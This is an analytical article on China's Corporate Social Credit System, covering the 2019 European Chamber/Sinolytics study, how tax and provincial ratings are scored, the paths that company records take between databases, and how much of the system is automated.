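# Jost Wübbeke, Sinolytics and China's Corporate Social Credit System

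## The study, who wrote it and how Jost Wübbeke is connected to it

China's Social Credit System is a set of programmes through which the state records how well people, companies and public bodies obey laws and meet their obligations, and acts on those records. Companies with good records can get better loan conditions or lighter supervision, while those with bad records can lose public contracts and may even have their managers barred from high-speed trains. In *The Social Credit System* (2019), Mapping China explains the Chinese term, *shehui xinyong*, as a record of trustworthiness and "not necessarily a score".

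Foreign debate has often assumed that every citizen gets a single number. Drinhausen and Brussee (2021), in *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, found no such number and no sign of one in the original plan. The government had concentrated on digital files that document legal compliance. Some pilot projects had used points to push people beyond what the law requires, but by then their organisers had ended them or made them voluntary. Thousands of documents regulate the system, and according to MERICS's summary of the same study they contain no clear definition of "credit". (MERICS is the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a research institute in Berlin.)

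Meissner (2017), in *Chinas gesellschaftliches Bonitätssystem*, traces the idea of a social credit system to the late 1990s, when a working group at the Institute of World Economics and Politics, a Chinese research institute, developed the basic concepts. One prominent member, Lin Junyue, had trained in the United States and begun his career there in credit checking. Local pilots followed in the early 2000s. In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, made the idea national policy with a plan for building the system between 2014 and 2020. According to *From Datafication to Data State*, an academic article on the system, the plan covered financial credit rating, the regulation of markets and society, and the promotion of values that the state endorses. The government wanted the basic structures in place by 2020 and gave the work to the central bank and the National Development and Reform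 Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry that coordinates the system. From August 2015 these two picked 43 cities and districts to test it.

The Corporate Social Credit System is the part of China's social credit system that applies to companies. A report for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2020) describes its first purpose as helping regulators bring offending companies into line where the legal system was too weak to do so. The corporate system shares a framework and logic with the schemes for individuals, but it has its own requirements and responsible authorities, and it developed faster. In mid-2019 the schemes for individuals were still pilots, while authorities already rated every company in China, foreign or Chinese, private or state-owned. Meissner reports that about 80 per cent of the data on the national exchange platform in 2017 concerned companies.

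### The study and its thesis

On 28 August 2019 the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, an association with more than 1,600 member companies, published *The Digital Hand* (2019), a study of China's Corporate Social Credit System. The Chamber worked on it with Sinolytics, a consultancy with offices in Berlin and Zurich that works only on China. In the foreword Jörg Wuttke, then the Chamber's president, credits Björn Conrad and Mirjam Meissner of Sinolytics with writing the study. It is less clear who commissioned it. The bank Vontobel wrote in *China's social scoring system is now affecting companies too* (2019) that the Chamber did. The Chamber's press release uses the phrase "in cooperation with Sinolytics", Sinolytics' page on the study uses "in partnership", and neither mentions a fee.

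The study is based on nearly 1,500 government documents available by July 2019, which Sinolytics keeps in a database. Central authorities had issued about 350 of them since 2013, and local authorities had issued the rest. The firm could also draw on its work with clients, most of them in the DAX 30, the index of Germany's largest listed companies at the time. The documents are good evidence of what the rules require, but much weaker evidence of what officials do with them. The firm's experience with clients might provide some of that evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

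China had long controlled foreign companies at the point of entry to its market. Joint venture requirements made them share ownership with a Chinese partner, and official catalogues listed the industries they could enter. Conrad and Meissner observe that the government was gradually removing such barriers while it built up the Corporate Social Credit System. Their main thesis is that the government can let companies in more freely because it is gaining a more precise way to steer them once they are operating in China. They add that the leadership sees working ratings as a precondition for opening the economy at all.

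They offer two observations in support. China's new free trade zones combined new opportunities for foreign companies with especially strict rating requirements. A new Foreign Investment Law was also due to take effect on 1 January 2020, and in their judgement the government needed the corporate ratings ready by then. Both observations fit the thesis, but they show only that the opening and the ratings coincided in time and place. Things would look much the same if China had opened its market for other reasons, such as pressure from trading partners, and had tightened supervision separately. The authors claim to explain the opening only "in part". *China's Corporate Social Credit System*, a later academic article, supports their account of the system's purpose. It describes data-based monitoring that adjusts both regulatory scrutiny and market access, but the claim that this system made the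 opening possible remains a conjecture.

### Wübbeke's part

Jost Wübbeke's name does not appear in the study, but he worked with both of its authors before they wrote it and works with them now. He headed, or according to Sinolytics' profile *Dr. Jost Wübbeke* co-headed, the Economy and Technology programme at MERICS. In June 2016 he and Meissner published an essay on data-driven rule. That December they published *Made in China 2025* (Wübbeke, Meissner and colleagues, 2016), on China's plan to become a high-tech power, with Conrad and two other colleagues. Conrad was then the institute's vice president for research. He left to start Sinolytics in 2018, according to GPPi's profile *Björn Conrad*, and Meissner followed him there.

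Wübbeke's published profiles give no date for his move to Sinolytics. He joined in 2018 at the earliest, since the firm began that year, and ChinaFile still listed him at MERICS in January 2017. An undated author page at TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, lists him as a director of Sinolytics. He is now a managing partner and works on industrial policy, rare earths and supply chains. Meissner, who heads the regulatory compliance team according to Sinolytics' *Our Team*, covers corporate social credit. Searches under Wübbeke's name in English and German found no public statement by him on the corporate system since he joined the firm. The only source for his views is the 2016 essay, which he wrote with a co-author and which is mostly about the state's power over society as a whole.

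### "IT-backed authoritarianism"

The essay appeared in Heilmann and Stepan's *China's Core Executive* (2016), a MERICS collection on how Xi Jinping governs. Meissner and Wübbeke worked from more than forty government documents of 2014 and 2015. They start from what China's leaders hope to gain. Information technology seems to offer these leaders better compliance with laws and social norms, less risk of social and economic instability and, in the end, a firmer hold on power. Other governments watch the internet too, the authors grant. But elsewhere the data usually lie in separate hands, with Google holding one set and a car insurer another, and nobody joins them up. (They except the intelligence services, which do not normally use what they know to influence ordinary people.)

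China planned to give every person and company a unique number, which the state would use to match records from traffic monitoring, courts, schools and hospitals. It could then add data from Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu on people's purchases, social media activity and movements. Meissner and Wübbeke call the result an "internet of surveillance" and say it did not yet exist.

Social credit is their example of how such data would change behaviour. People already behave differently when they think someone is watching, and the system adds rewards and penalties. It resembles Western credit scoring, but it also assesses obedience to rules and "socially responsible" conduct as the leadership defines it. They imagine a professional driver who speeds. The car's monitoring system registers it, the employer's rating drops, and the company cannot take part in the next public tender. A neighbour with an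 excellent record gets a visa sooner, and might end a friendship with someone whose low score would pull down his own. They consider this subtler than violence, because users see a convenient online service and do not notice the political aims built into its algorithms.

They do not treat all of this as bad. They write that many Chinese welcome the idea because they see a great deal of distrust and antisocial behaviour around them and want something done about companies that pollute or neglect safety at work. The authors mainly object that the Communist Party alone decides what counts as good behaviour. The plans expressly covered lawyers, teachers, journalists and non-governmental organisations, and they thought the party's past directives for such groups suggested that ideological loyalty would count heavily.

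Meissner and Wübbeke give two arguments for the title's claim that information technology strengthens authoritarian rule. First, algorithms can apply the party's principles at any hour, which leaves less room for bias, bribery and case-by-case decisions, and makes the party less dependent on officials, courts and police. Second, provinces and companies would hand over their data and receive some information in return, but only the central government would hold the complete set, which would shift power to the centre. Meissner and Wübbeke also expected that a society with perfect enforcement would stagnate in the long run, because new ideas often begin as departures from a norm. They expected other authoritarian governments, above all in Asia and the Arab world, to want the technology.

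They were more careful about feasibility. They doubted whether China had the technical ability, and they pointed out that merging the databases of ministries and provinces redistributes power, which gives the databases' owners a reason to resist. They still judged the plans realistic unless a severe shock or an economic crisis occurred.

The essay's picture of individuals with scores has held up badly against what Drinhausen and Brussee found five years later. Its argument about discretion is also weaker than it looks, because someone still has to decide whether to inspect a factory and what to record afterwards, so an algorithm that processes the entries leaves much of the human judgement in place. The doubts expressed in the essay have held up better, since Drinhausen and Brussee still found in 2021 that trouble with sharing data was holding the system back.

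### From the 2017 paper to the study

Meissner's 2017 paper shifted the argument from society to the market. She argued that the core purpose of social credit was to steer market participants, although foreign newspapers wrote about citizens. Her key concept is the "self-restraint" of enterprises, an official phrase. If ratings update automatically and directly affect a company's business opportunities, the company will correct itself, and the state can limit its visible role to setting rules, standards and algorithms. She also thought the pressure would extend beyond legal compliance, giving companies an incentive to follow the government's industrial policy, such as its quotas for vehicles with alternative engines.

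Meissner's account of scoring was closer to the later evidence than the essay's. She did not expect each company to receive a uniform rating. She described a decentralised market in which central authorities, individual sectors, commercial agencies and the central bank each produced their own assessments, though she did not rule out a merger once the technology allowed it. She also noted that much of the data probably still existed only on paper.

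Meissner already makes the study's argument about market access. She calls social credit a counterweight to China's plans to open its markets, because the number of restricted industries would shrink but only companies with clean records would benefit. Some free trade zones, she writes, were already testing this link. She advised business associations to plan how to influence the way China implemented the system. In July 2017 Conrad, still at MERICS, presented the institute's findings to the European Chamber's members in Beijing, as the Chamber reported in *The Impact of Big Data* (2017). *The Digital Hand* followed two years later. It covered individual ratings in much more detail, and a consultancy had taken the research institute's place.

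That change matters for how one reads the study, because Sinolytics sells help with what it advises companies to do, which is to find out which ratings apply to them, look for gaps in their compliance and keep watching for changes. The last page of the Chamber's study presents preparing companies for China's changing regulation as one of the firm's most specialised services. The firm gains if readers find the system far-reaching, urgent and hard to follow without help. The Chamber wanted attention as well. In his foreword, Wuttke writes of sounding "alarm bells" and of a system that could mean life or death for individual companies.

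Conrad and Meissner's own chapters are more sober than the foreword. Wuttke writes of full implementation by the end of 2020, but they call that date "somewhat misleading" because parts of the system were running before 2014 and others would take years beyond 2020. They report that authorities applied many sanctions late or incompletely, that data-sharing remained weak, and that the use of big data fell far short of its potential. In many cases, Conrad and Meissner could not tell which breaches would put a company on a blacklist, an official list of serious offenders. They saw these gaps as a reason for companies to hurry, and told them to use the time left before a test run of the new mechanisms, which they expected as early as September 2019.

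## How companies are scored

Companies can follow Conrad and Meissner's advice to prepare only if they can find out what the authorities rate. In the European Chamber's study, the two describe a pair of instruments that authorities use side by side. A scale rating covers one subject, such as tax or customs, and gives the company points or a letter grade, for example from 0 to 1,000 or from AAA to D. Its requirements are usually spread over up to five official documents. A compliance record involves no score. Many Chinese laws and regulations since 2013, including the Advertisement Law and the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, contain an easily overlooked clause under which a breach goes into the credit database and may lead to a blacklist. Conrad and Meissner expected some compliance records to become scale ratings later, perhaps beginning with cybersecurity.

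They estimate that a multinational with a large business in China faces about 30 ratings and compliance records. These are based on about 300 rating requirements, which are specific duties that an authority rates the company on. Smaller companies face fewer, though a core set applies to every company. The study covers only tax and customs in detail, so readers cannot check the count of 300. The figure also depends on how finely one divides the duties. The current tax rule, for example, has more than 80 numbered items, some of them nearly identical.

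A conventional rule separates legal from illegal conduct, and a company that obeys it gains nothing by doing more. On a scale, one small breach lowers the score a little, ten lower it a lot, and each grade brings different treatment. Conrad and Meissner conclude that managers must think about where on the scale they want their company to be. In tax, at least, this choice is limited, because tax offices deduct points for breaches of duties that companies already have. A company cannot lawfully plan to file late, but it can decide how much to spend on preventing small mistakes and correcting them quickly. Ratings that reward companies for doing more than the law requires, such as the overall score in Zhejiang province, leave more room for choice.

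### The tax rating

The study's main example is the tax rating, one of the oldest and most developed ratings. Tax offices have graded companies every year since 2015, at first under a 2014 rule. The State Taxation Administration (国家税务总局, 2025) has since merged that rule and its amendments into a new one, in force from 1 July 2025, which also covers social insurance contributions. A company still starts with a number of points, the tax office deducts a published amount for each breach, and the remainder decides the grade. A company with 90 points or more gets an A, from 70 to below 90 a B, from 40 to below 70 a C, and below 40 a D. A further grade, M, is for new companies and for those that keep at least 70 points but had no business income that year.

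According to the study, every company starts from 100 points, but even in 2019 this was true only of companies with complete records for the year, including the result of a tax check. A notice by the State Taxation Administration (2020) eased this condition by accepting a check from any time in the past three years. Companies without one started from 90. Since 2025, a company without a check starts from 93 if it has filed declarations for both tax and social insurance. According to an official commentary, *Interpretation of the Announcement on the Measures for Tax and Fee Payment Credit*, credit rests on information, so companies with fuller records should have more room for error. A company without a check can lose at most 3 points and keep its A.

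Take an invented maker of pumps. It has traded for five years, had a B last year and has had no tax check in the past three years, so it starts from 93. During the year it makes the following mistakes. (Assume that it owes no separate deduction for late payment.)

| Mistake | Points lost | Corrected after | Points returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two monthly tax returns filed late | 10 | 2 days each | 10 |
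| One financial statement filed late | 3 | 20 days | 2.4 |
| A new bank account reported late | 5 | 60 days | 3 |
| Total | 18 | | 15.4 |

Before any correction the company has 93 − 18 = 75 points, a B. Under the published repair table, a company that corrects mistakes of this kind within three days gets back all the points it lost. It gets back 80 per cent within 30 days, 60 per cent within 90 days and 40 per cent after that. The pump maker therefore ends with 75 + 15.4 = 90.4 points, an A. It does not have to apply to get the points back if it corrects the mistakes before the tax office starts the yearly evaluation. Under the 2020 notice it would have started from 90 and needed every lost point back to get an A. That would have been hard, because the full return of points for corrections within three days is new, and the two lowest rates used to be 40 and 20 per cent.

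Take a second company, which inspectors did examine. They found that it had underpaid its tax by 60,000 yuan in a year when it owed 1.2 million. Once it has paid the tax, the interest and any fine, it loses 3 + (60,000 ÷ 1,200,000) × 10 = 3.5 points. It started from 100, so it finishes with 96.5 and an A. It scores higher than the pump maker, even though the pump maker had paid its tax in full, because companies with an inspection on file get a higher starting score.

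Conrad and Meissner warn that the ratings have limited tolerance for even minor infringements, which is true for a company that wants an A. It is much harder to fall to a D through small mistakes. The pump maker would have to file its monthly return late eleven times and never repair its score (93 − 55 = 38). A serious offence leads to a D more quickly because the tax office assigns the grade directly, whatever the company's points. Such offences include issuing false VAT invoices, failing to pay what the tax office has ordered, and evading at least 100,000 yuan in tax when that is at least a tenth of the tax due. The list also covers other serious cases that the tax authorities identify.

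Past grades also affect a company's score. When the study appeared, any D carried over into the following year. Since the 2020 notice, a company that fell to D on points instead loses 11 extra points in the next evaluation. A directly assigned D still stands for a second year and rules out an A in the third. Companies can now shorten this through repair, after a waiting time that depends on the offence. Before 2025, they generally had to go twelve months without a new breach before applying, but some now need only three or six. Good grades have a smaller effect, with each A adding one point to the next year's starting score, up to the limit of 100.

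According to the study, company and personal ratings affect each other. A manager's D as a taxpayer lowers the company's rating to D, and a company's D lowers the ratings of the managers responsible. Under the rule now in force, a D passes mainly from one company to another through the person responsible. If a company gets a D, so does any company that this person later registers or takes charge of. The official commentary defines this person as the legal representative, another head who acts for the company, or someone whom a court has found to be actually responsible. A company also loses 5 points if its legal representative or finance chief fails to complete the annual settlement of personal income tax.

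Conrad and Meissner thought that a company's ratings from different authorities might lower one another in a "vicious cycle", although they could not yet trace this in practice. The current tax rule offers little support for that fear. Tax offices note a company's best and worst grades from customs, the market regulator, environmental authorities and banks, but they deduct no points for them. They do deduct 11 points for particular mismatches with other authorities' data, for example when a company has more bank accounts than it reported. The study also found that media reports could influence the tax rating, which worried many companies. The current rule no longer names the media as a source, but its list of sources is open-ended.

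The study calls this step "algorithm-based" rating. For tax, the algorithm is a public table of points that an accountant could apply by hand. It does not learn from data or predict how a company will behave, and the deductions are the same across the country. Officials still have to judge, for example, whether an underpayment was a mistake or evasion. For some other ratings, the weights were not public, according to the study.

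Official figures reported by Li (2026) in *Market entities' credit performance up* show that the tax authorities evaluated 54.67 million businesses in 2026 and gave 7.88 million of them, or 14.4 per cent, an A. They classed 47.11 million as creditworthy. About 9.72 million businesses had a better grade than the year before, and 18.15 million had repaired their records, 29.8 per cent more than in 2025. Fan Yong, a dean at the Central University of Finance and Economics, told Li that awareness of compliance was growing. Awareness may be growing, but this was also the first yearly evaluation since the authorities raised many starting scores and made repair easier, and both changes would lift grades even if companies behaved as before.

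### From the "meta-score" to a national grade

A tax grade covers only tax, but the government has also been developing a "comprehensive public credit evaluation" to judge a company overall. The study calls this a "meta-score". In mid-2019, official guidance had only just confirmed that the score was being prepared. Conrad and Meissner could not tell how authorities would combine the many separate ratings or what they would use the result for. Zhejiang, a rich coastal province south of Shanghai, was already testing the calculation.

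By June 2022, according to *China's Corporate Social Credit System*, only 12 provinces and municipalities had published scoring standards, and only Zhejiang and Shandong had finished a digital system for applying them. An undated Sinolytics briefing describes the score as a risk signal for authorities and lenders that carries no direct punishment. Only a few regions published companies' scores, and some did not show companies their own.

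In March 2025 the General Offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council (2025) called for a national system for evaluating companies, built on this overall score. The State Council's General Office set out the details in its *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (29 March 2026). The NDRC is to give each company an overall grade, and the authority in charge of each sector is to give a sector grade. Both grades should in principle run from A to D, and companies must be re-evaluated at least once every 12 months. Authorities must publish their rules, and companies may look up their own results and object to them.

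The plan also outlines how the overall grade affects the sector grades. Each sector authority must count the overall grade as one factor in its own rating, but chooses how much weight to give it. A company with a D overall cannot get an A in any sector. The meta-score therefore feeds into the separate ratings, although in 2019 one might have expected it to replace them. This again makes it possible for one bad record to lower a company's other ratings. If the plan also applies to the tax rating, the tax authorities will have to change a rule under which they only note other authorities' grades.

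Much of the plan restrains local governments. If the responsible ministry has no national rules for rating companies in a sector, local authorities should not rate them unless the ministry approves the local rules. Ministries must find and remove local schemes that depart from national rules without permission by the end of 2026. The plan also forbids authorities from using credit evaluation as a pretext to create barriers to market entry or protect local firms. The ban suggests that Beijing considered this a real risk and perhaps had seen it happen.

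Beijing's draft *Measures for Credit Evaluation and Dynamic Management of Water-Construction Market Entities* (2025) already listed the overall grade among its indicators for rating firms. In April 2026, GMT8 Press reported in *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026) that the NDRC and other departments had issued a new national catalogue with 13 categories of public credit information. The plan says that data for the grades should in principle come from such information. It is harder to judge whether ministries have removed local schemes as ordered, since the deadline has not yet passed. Local governments that built their own ratings may be slow to give them up.

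### "Impartial algorithms" and the Zhejiang scores

In the study's foreword, Wuttke hoped that enforcement would be equal once "impartial algorithms" processed the data. Conrad and Meissner agreed that automatic calculation could remove much of the arbitrariness, but said equal treatment was still not guaranteed, because officials could examine some companies more closely than others and Chinese firms might get better information from the authorities.

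In *China's Corporate Social Credit System*, law professors Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt analyzed company scores from Zhejiang because it was the only province that published them. A company there could score up to 1,000 points: 450 for compliance, 195 for finance and taxation, 185 for "social responsibility", 90 for governance (which covered product quality, safety and the environment) and 80 for basic data about the company and its key people. In most categories, a company started with full points and lost them for bad conduct. In social responsibility, it started from zero and earned points through government awards, places on official lists of well-behaved companies, charitable donations and volunteer work.

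Lin and Milhaupt collected the scores, as of 1 July 2021, of all 531 companies headquartered in Zhejiang and listed on China's domestic stock market. About 74 per cent had the top rating, "excellent", which required 850 points. The average company had more than 96 per cent of the available points in every component except social responsibility, where it had 38 per cent. Companies could therefore raise their scores mainly through awards and good works, and Lin and Milhaupt suggest that this could nudge private firms towards causes that the Communist Party favours.

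They then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how the score varies with one characteristic while holding others constant. The regression covers 414 companies, because the data on executives ended in March 2018. A company counted as politically connected if its chief executive or at least one director had held a government or party post at or above the level of division head, a middle rank in the bureaucracy. By this measure, 54 per cent were connected. They controlled for size, age, debt, profitability, state ownership, industry and city, among other things.

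Connected companies scored 10.5 points higher on average, a difference that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The advantage is modest, at roughly a fifth of the typical variation around the average (about 49 points), and would change a company's rating only near a boundary. Companies with more formal ties to the state, either through state ownership or a role for the party written into their charters, did not score significantly higher once other factors were controlled for. Companies that borrowed heavily tended to score lower, while profitability made no significant difference.

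Lin and Milhaupt attribute the advantage of connected companies to the social responsibility component, the only one in which they found a statistically significant difference. They conclude that these firms collect "soft merits" from the party-state, and they found no evidence that the firms comply better with the law. Their figures support this less firmly than their summary suggests. Connected companies scored 4.5 points higher in social responsibility, significant only at the looser 10 per cent level, and 4.7 points higher in compliance, which was not significant. Social responsibility therefore accounts for less than half of the total advantage. Connected companies may also have had cleaner records, or officials may have been more reluctant to penalise them, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

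The study acknowledges other limits. It used only the first scores published by one province, and it calls for data from other places and over a longer period. The sample also leaves out the small private firms and unlisted foreign subsidiaries that make up much of the market. Because the study compares companies at a single moment, it cannot show that appointing a former official to the board would raise a company's score.

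Even so, the study gives good reason to doubt the foreword's hope. A computer can apply the same table to every company and still favour well-connected ones, if the table awards points for things they obtain more easily. Whether the national grade also favours them depends on what the NDRC counts. Under the 2026 plan, authorities may add other information they hold if it reflects a company's credit, and they are to consider sector grades when they hand out awards and subsidies. If awards also raise the grade, as they do in Zhejiang, companies that start with good connections could increase their advantage each year.

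## How company data is collected and how much is automated

In the European Chamber's study, Conrad and Meissner describe three ways authorities collect the data they use to rate companies: companies report on themselves, officials inspect them, and in a few places sensors and other digital tools supply information without a visit.

### Filings, inspections and live data

Companies send data both to the central credit database and to individual authorities. This data includes tax returns, but Conrad and Meissner warn that officials may also use what a company submits when it applies for a licence or product certification. They analysed the data that Sinolytics' multinational clients submit and found that authorities were asking for more data, in more detail, than in earlier years. They attribute much of the increase to the Corporate Social Credit System. Drinhausen and Brussee similarly argue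 that the system adds noticeably to what companies must report, but creates no substantial new duties on how they behave.

A company that breaks a rule is unlikely to report it, so authorities also need inspections. In 2019 they still coordinated these poorly, and the State Council wanted them to adopt a method called "two random selections, one public release", in which an authority pairs a randomly drawn company with a randomly drawn inspector and publishes the result. Conrad and Meissner expected this to leave companies less room for bargaining, because they could no longer build a relationship with their inspector in advance. Authorities were also compiling catalogues of which office checks what, to avoid duplicate work and to let superiors judge how well each office performed.

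Random matching makes it harder to arrange for a friendly inspector, but it does not control what the inspector writes down. Kendra Schaefer and her colleagues at the consultancy Trivium China found in their 2020 report for the US commission, *China's Corporate Social Credit System*, that the rules fixed which types of violation could lead to a blacklist. They also found that officials still decided which violations to pursue and how severely to treat them. The choice of company is not purely random, because a poor rating brings more inspections. If two companies are equally careless, the one that officials visit more often will probably end up with the worse record, which then justifies further visits.

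The study's best example of remote monitoring is Jiangsu, a wealthy coastal province next to Shanghai. A December 2018 measure required companies there to measure their factories' emissions continuously and send the readings to the authorities. Jiangsu was also testing an environmental rating that updated automatically from these readings, while most other ratings changed once a year. Under a yearly rating, a factory that exceeds its limit in March may keep its old grade for months unless an inspector visits. With live data, the grade can fall almost at once and presumably recover sooner too.

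A sensor on a chimney cannot detect waste that the factory dumps elsewhere, and someone has to check that the readings have not been falsified. Conrad and Meissner themselves call Jiangsu one of only a few cases of high-tech monitoring. A year later, Trivium reported that China was piloting tools to detect excess emissions remotely, but it knew of no case in which automatic data collection had led to a penalty without a human regulator stepping in. The two accounts are compatible if Jiangsu's software changed the rating and an official still decided what to do about it.

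### The path of one record

Suppose the invented pump maker from the tax example is based in Wuxi, a city in Jiangsu, and the local market regulator fines it for a misleading advertisement. *Trust is good, control is better*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University (Knight, 2025), reports that officials in offices like this one type such a decision into their office's own system and then enter it again in the social credit network. By the end of 2021, Wuxi had submitted more than two million entries in this way. About 1.86 million concerned licences and 160,000 concerned penalties, so most of what the city recorded was routine.

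The entry includes the company's Unified Social Credit Code, a number that China has given every registered company since 2015. It works like a tax number that all authorities share. Without it, an office in another province could confuse the pump maker with a firm of a similar name, or fail to notice that two files belong to the same company. Commercial data firms also use the code to add government records to their own.

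The record goes from Wuxi to the province's Public Credit Information Centre, which has kept a database on companies and other organisations since 2011. The centre passes data on to the National Credit Information Sharing Platform, the central database that the NDRC and the State Information Center have run since October 2015. According to Knight, Jiangsu was the first province to connect its system to the national one. By the end of 2020, Jiangsu had sent 3.5 billion pieces of information to the platform and received 191 million entries on tax violations and other breaches.

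The national platform classes the data it receives as public, partly public (it publishes good ratings, for instance, but not bad ones) or for officials only. A fine classed as public appears on CreditChina, the platform's website. It should also appear in the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System, a separate register. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the national market regulator, runs this register, which dates from December 2016. In 2019 Conrad and Meissner considered it the fullest public source on a company's record, though still incomplete. Private services such as Qichacha and Tianyancha take data from it, add court cases, patents and trademarks, and charge a small fee for full access. A customer in another province could therefore learn of a company's fine within minutes.

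In 2019, the system largely worked as intended for tax ratings. A bad rating appeared on all the platforms linked to the central database. Environmental and customs ratings, however, often got no further than a local database or the responsible authority's own system. Offices elsewhere could not act on ratings they never received, which is one reason authorities failed to apply many sanctions.

Drinhausen and Brussee later reported that, for various sector blacklists, only 10 to 25 per cent of the records effectively reached the central databases, and that even the best-standardised databases were no more than 90 per cent complete. In one case, a platform listed a serious offence by a foreign company, but another platform that should have shown it did not. A clean search result is therefore weak evidence that a company has a clean record. Bad entries can also be wrong. Conrad and Meissner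 report that when Sinolytics' clients asked the relevant authority about a poor rating, a significant number discovered a government error, such as a faulty data transfer, which the authority usually corrected quickly.

Slow software explains only part of this. Knight explains that China's leaders divide authority among many small units, partly to stop rival interests from combining against the centre, and accept some inefficiency as a result. Each locality then develops its own system, and the technical and legal standards often do not match. Officials also compete for promotion, so they have little reason to help a neighbouring district, and more computing power would not change these incentives.

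Even so, Knight reports that Jiangsu's centre held 6.9 billion pieces of credit information at the end of 2020. About 81 per cent concerned individuals, roughly the reverse of the national proportion Meissner reported for 2017. The remaining 1.3 billion pieces covered about four million companies and other organisations, or some 320 each. This average is a poor measure of how closely the province watches them, because a renewed licence and a serious offence each count as one item.

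### The plan for "Internet+ Monitoring"

In the foreword to the European Chamber's study, Wuttke describes real-time systems that collect Big Data and immediately detect whether a company complies. But a few pages later, Conrad and Meissner write that authorities in 2019 still did most of their monitoring with static information from companies and inspections. Wuttke describes the government's aim as though it were already the practice.

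Conrad and Meissner thought the gap might close soon because the government was building the National "Internet+ Monitoring" System, a new database above the existing ones. It was to combine government inspection data and ratings with ratings from selected commercial agencies and data from online shopping platforms. It would also take in video surveillance footage and complaints from the public, including reports of pollution and online rumours. For companies, this came close to the "internet of surveillance" that Meissner and Wübbeke had described in 2016.

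A group of five Chinese companies had won the contract. Taiji Computer led the group and was responsible for combining the data sources, while Huawei supplied servers and cloud infrastructure. Alibaba and Tencent were to analyse companies' ratings and records, with Alibaba partly using company ratings from its Sesame Credit business. VisionVera, a video surveillance firm, was to contribute its video data.

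Conrad and Meissner expected a test version of the system in September 2019 and a final version by the end of that year. The system was to cover all relevant data and all regions by the end of 2020, followed by three to five years of gradual improvement. On that schedule, the improvements should have been finished by the end of 2025.

Evidence from the following years suggests that the more ambitious parts did not reach companies' credit files on time. In November 2020 Trivium studied technical manuals, data catalogues and procurement documents, and found no sign that the files could take direct input from remote sensors, video with facial recognition, social media or records of online purchases. The files held mainly government records on whether companies had complied with the rules. The monitoring platform may still have opened, since officials could run it without connecting it to the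 credit files. But Conrad and Meissner's warning depended on that connection, because they expected the platform to fix the lack of data integration that kept the Corporate Social Credit System from working fully.

It is also unclear how much the technology companies were involved. Drinhausen and Brussee wrote that the private tech sector was still excluded from developing the official Social Credit System. That is hard to reconcile with a contract for Alibaba and Tencent, unless the companies supplied software to the government without helping to decide who is trustworthy. The separation between these roles was looser at the local level. Jiangsu had agreements to share data with 13 banks and 57 credit service providers, as Knight reports, and Alibaba's finance arm ran a lending scheme with one of the province's counties.

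Some announced links never appeared. Suzhou, another city in Jiangsu, gives residents points for good conduct, and there was once talk of showing these points to drivers for the ride-hailing company DiDi before they accepted a passenger. Knight found no sign that this happened. This case concerns individuals, but it is a good reason to be careful with company schemes known only from an announcement or a contract.

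### How much was automated

Trivium, MERICS and Knight worked from different material and came to similar conclusions. Trivium judged the degree of automation low and thought that commentators inside and outside China had overstated the technology. Drinhausen and Brussee of MERICS called the Social Credit System the "least digitised" of China's technology-driven monitoring schemes. Official documents mentioned big data and AI, but most of the work they required was building databases and sharing information. "Digitalisation" could mean no more than uploading a spreadsheet. Knight found that for many local credit centres the system was "a much more manual technology" than its image suggests. In the thesis's list of propositions, Knight adds that Western coverage is far more "Black Mirror" (a television series about technological dystopias) than the system itself.

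The sources differ more on where the system was heading. Drinhausen and Brussee point to a January 2021 change to China's Administrative Penalties Law, intended to have people evaluate digitally collected evidence, and conclude that social credit was not moving towards automation. This may go too far, because a rule about evidence for penalties does not stop an authority from using software to decide whom to inspect. Trivium expected algorithms to play a growing part in such decisions. It worried that companies would struggle to check whether a machine's recommendation was fair.

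Suzhou's Qixintong platform assesses businesses in 11 areas and 34 subcategories, and searches the data for early signs of credit risk. According to Knight, it held more than 100 million pieces of data on over 720,000 companies by the end of 2020. Companies, banks and government offices could use it to make decisions. We cannot tell from the database's size how often the warnings were right, or what officials did when they received one.

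Low automation in social credit is also poor evidence of what the Chinese state can do elsewhere. Drinhausen and Brussee note that more invasive security platforms had advanced quickly and with far fewer limits. The government seems to have had the technology or been able to buy it, and to have used it first for policing.

Most of this evidence describes the years up to 2021, before language models could read contracts and company filings well. Some newer evidence comes from the rules of 2025 and 2026. The tax authorities almost certainly need software to grade tens of millions of businesses a year, but that software applies a published table of points. The national plan of March 2026 calls for a new overall grade at least once a year, which is far less frequent than the continuous ratings that Jiangsu was testing in 2018. These rules show that two of the most important company ratings do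 not depend on AI, though the authorities could still be using it internally, for example to pick out suspicious tax returns.

### Simple rules, pooled records and better AI

The Corporate Social Credit System suggests that a state can use much simpler means to get some of the influence people fear it would gain from an AI system that watches everyone and decides by itself. The state needs rules that companies can read, a common identification number for each company, and offices that check one another's records. Knight reports that 11 provincial departments in Jiangsu queried the credit database 14.7 million times between 2015 and 2020. From 2016 to 2020, the province gave only slightly more than 100 million yuan (about 14 million dollars) in special funds to 112 social credit projects.

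Officials quickly adapted the social credit system to the pandemic. On 11 February 2020 Jiangsu's credit office asked departments and localities for updated lists of people and companies that had broken the rules. Within a month 24 cities and districts had changed their social credit rules. The changes, which needed no new technology, let authorities use the system against companies that hoarded goods, raised prices unfairly or sold fake medical supplies. Authorities also relaxed it for businesses that had missed payments or broken contracts because of the pandemic. Knight's evidence covers the rules that offices issued, so it is less clear how far companies changed their behaviour in response.

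Better AI would probably help most by reducing the work of checking companies. Authorities inspect a sample because they don't have enough people to inspect every company, and Suzhou's credit office had only 13 full-time staff. A model could process every filing and compare what a company told the tax office with what it told customs, so that inspectors visit only companies whose figures differ. Random selection would matter less, and small breaches that nobody now has time to look for would become much easier to find.

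AI would help less with the problems that hindered the system in its first years. A model cannot compare records that one office refuses to share with another. If it works from a faulty entry, it may spread the error to more decisions before anyone notices. Trivium warned that this risk exists even without advanced AI, because pooling the files gives every recorded infraction more weight, including any entered by a biased or corrupt official.

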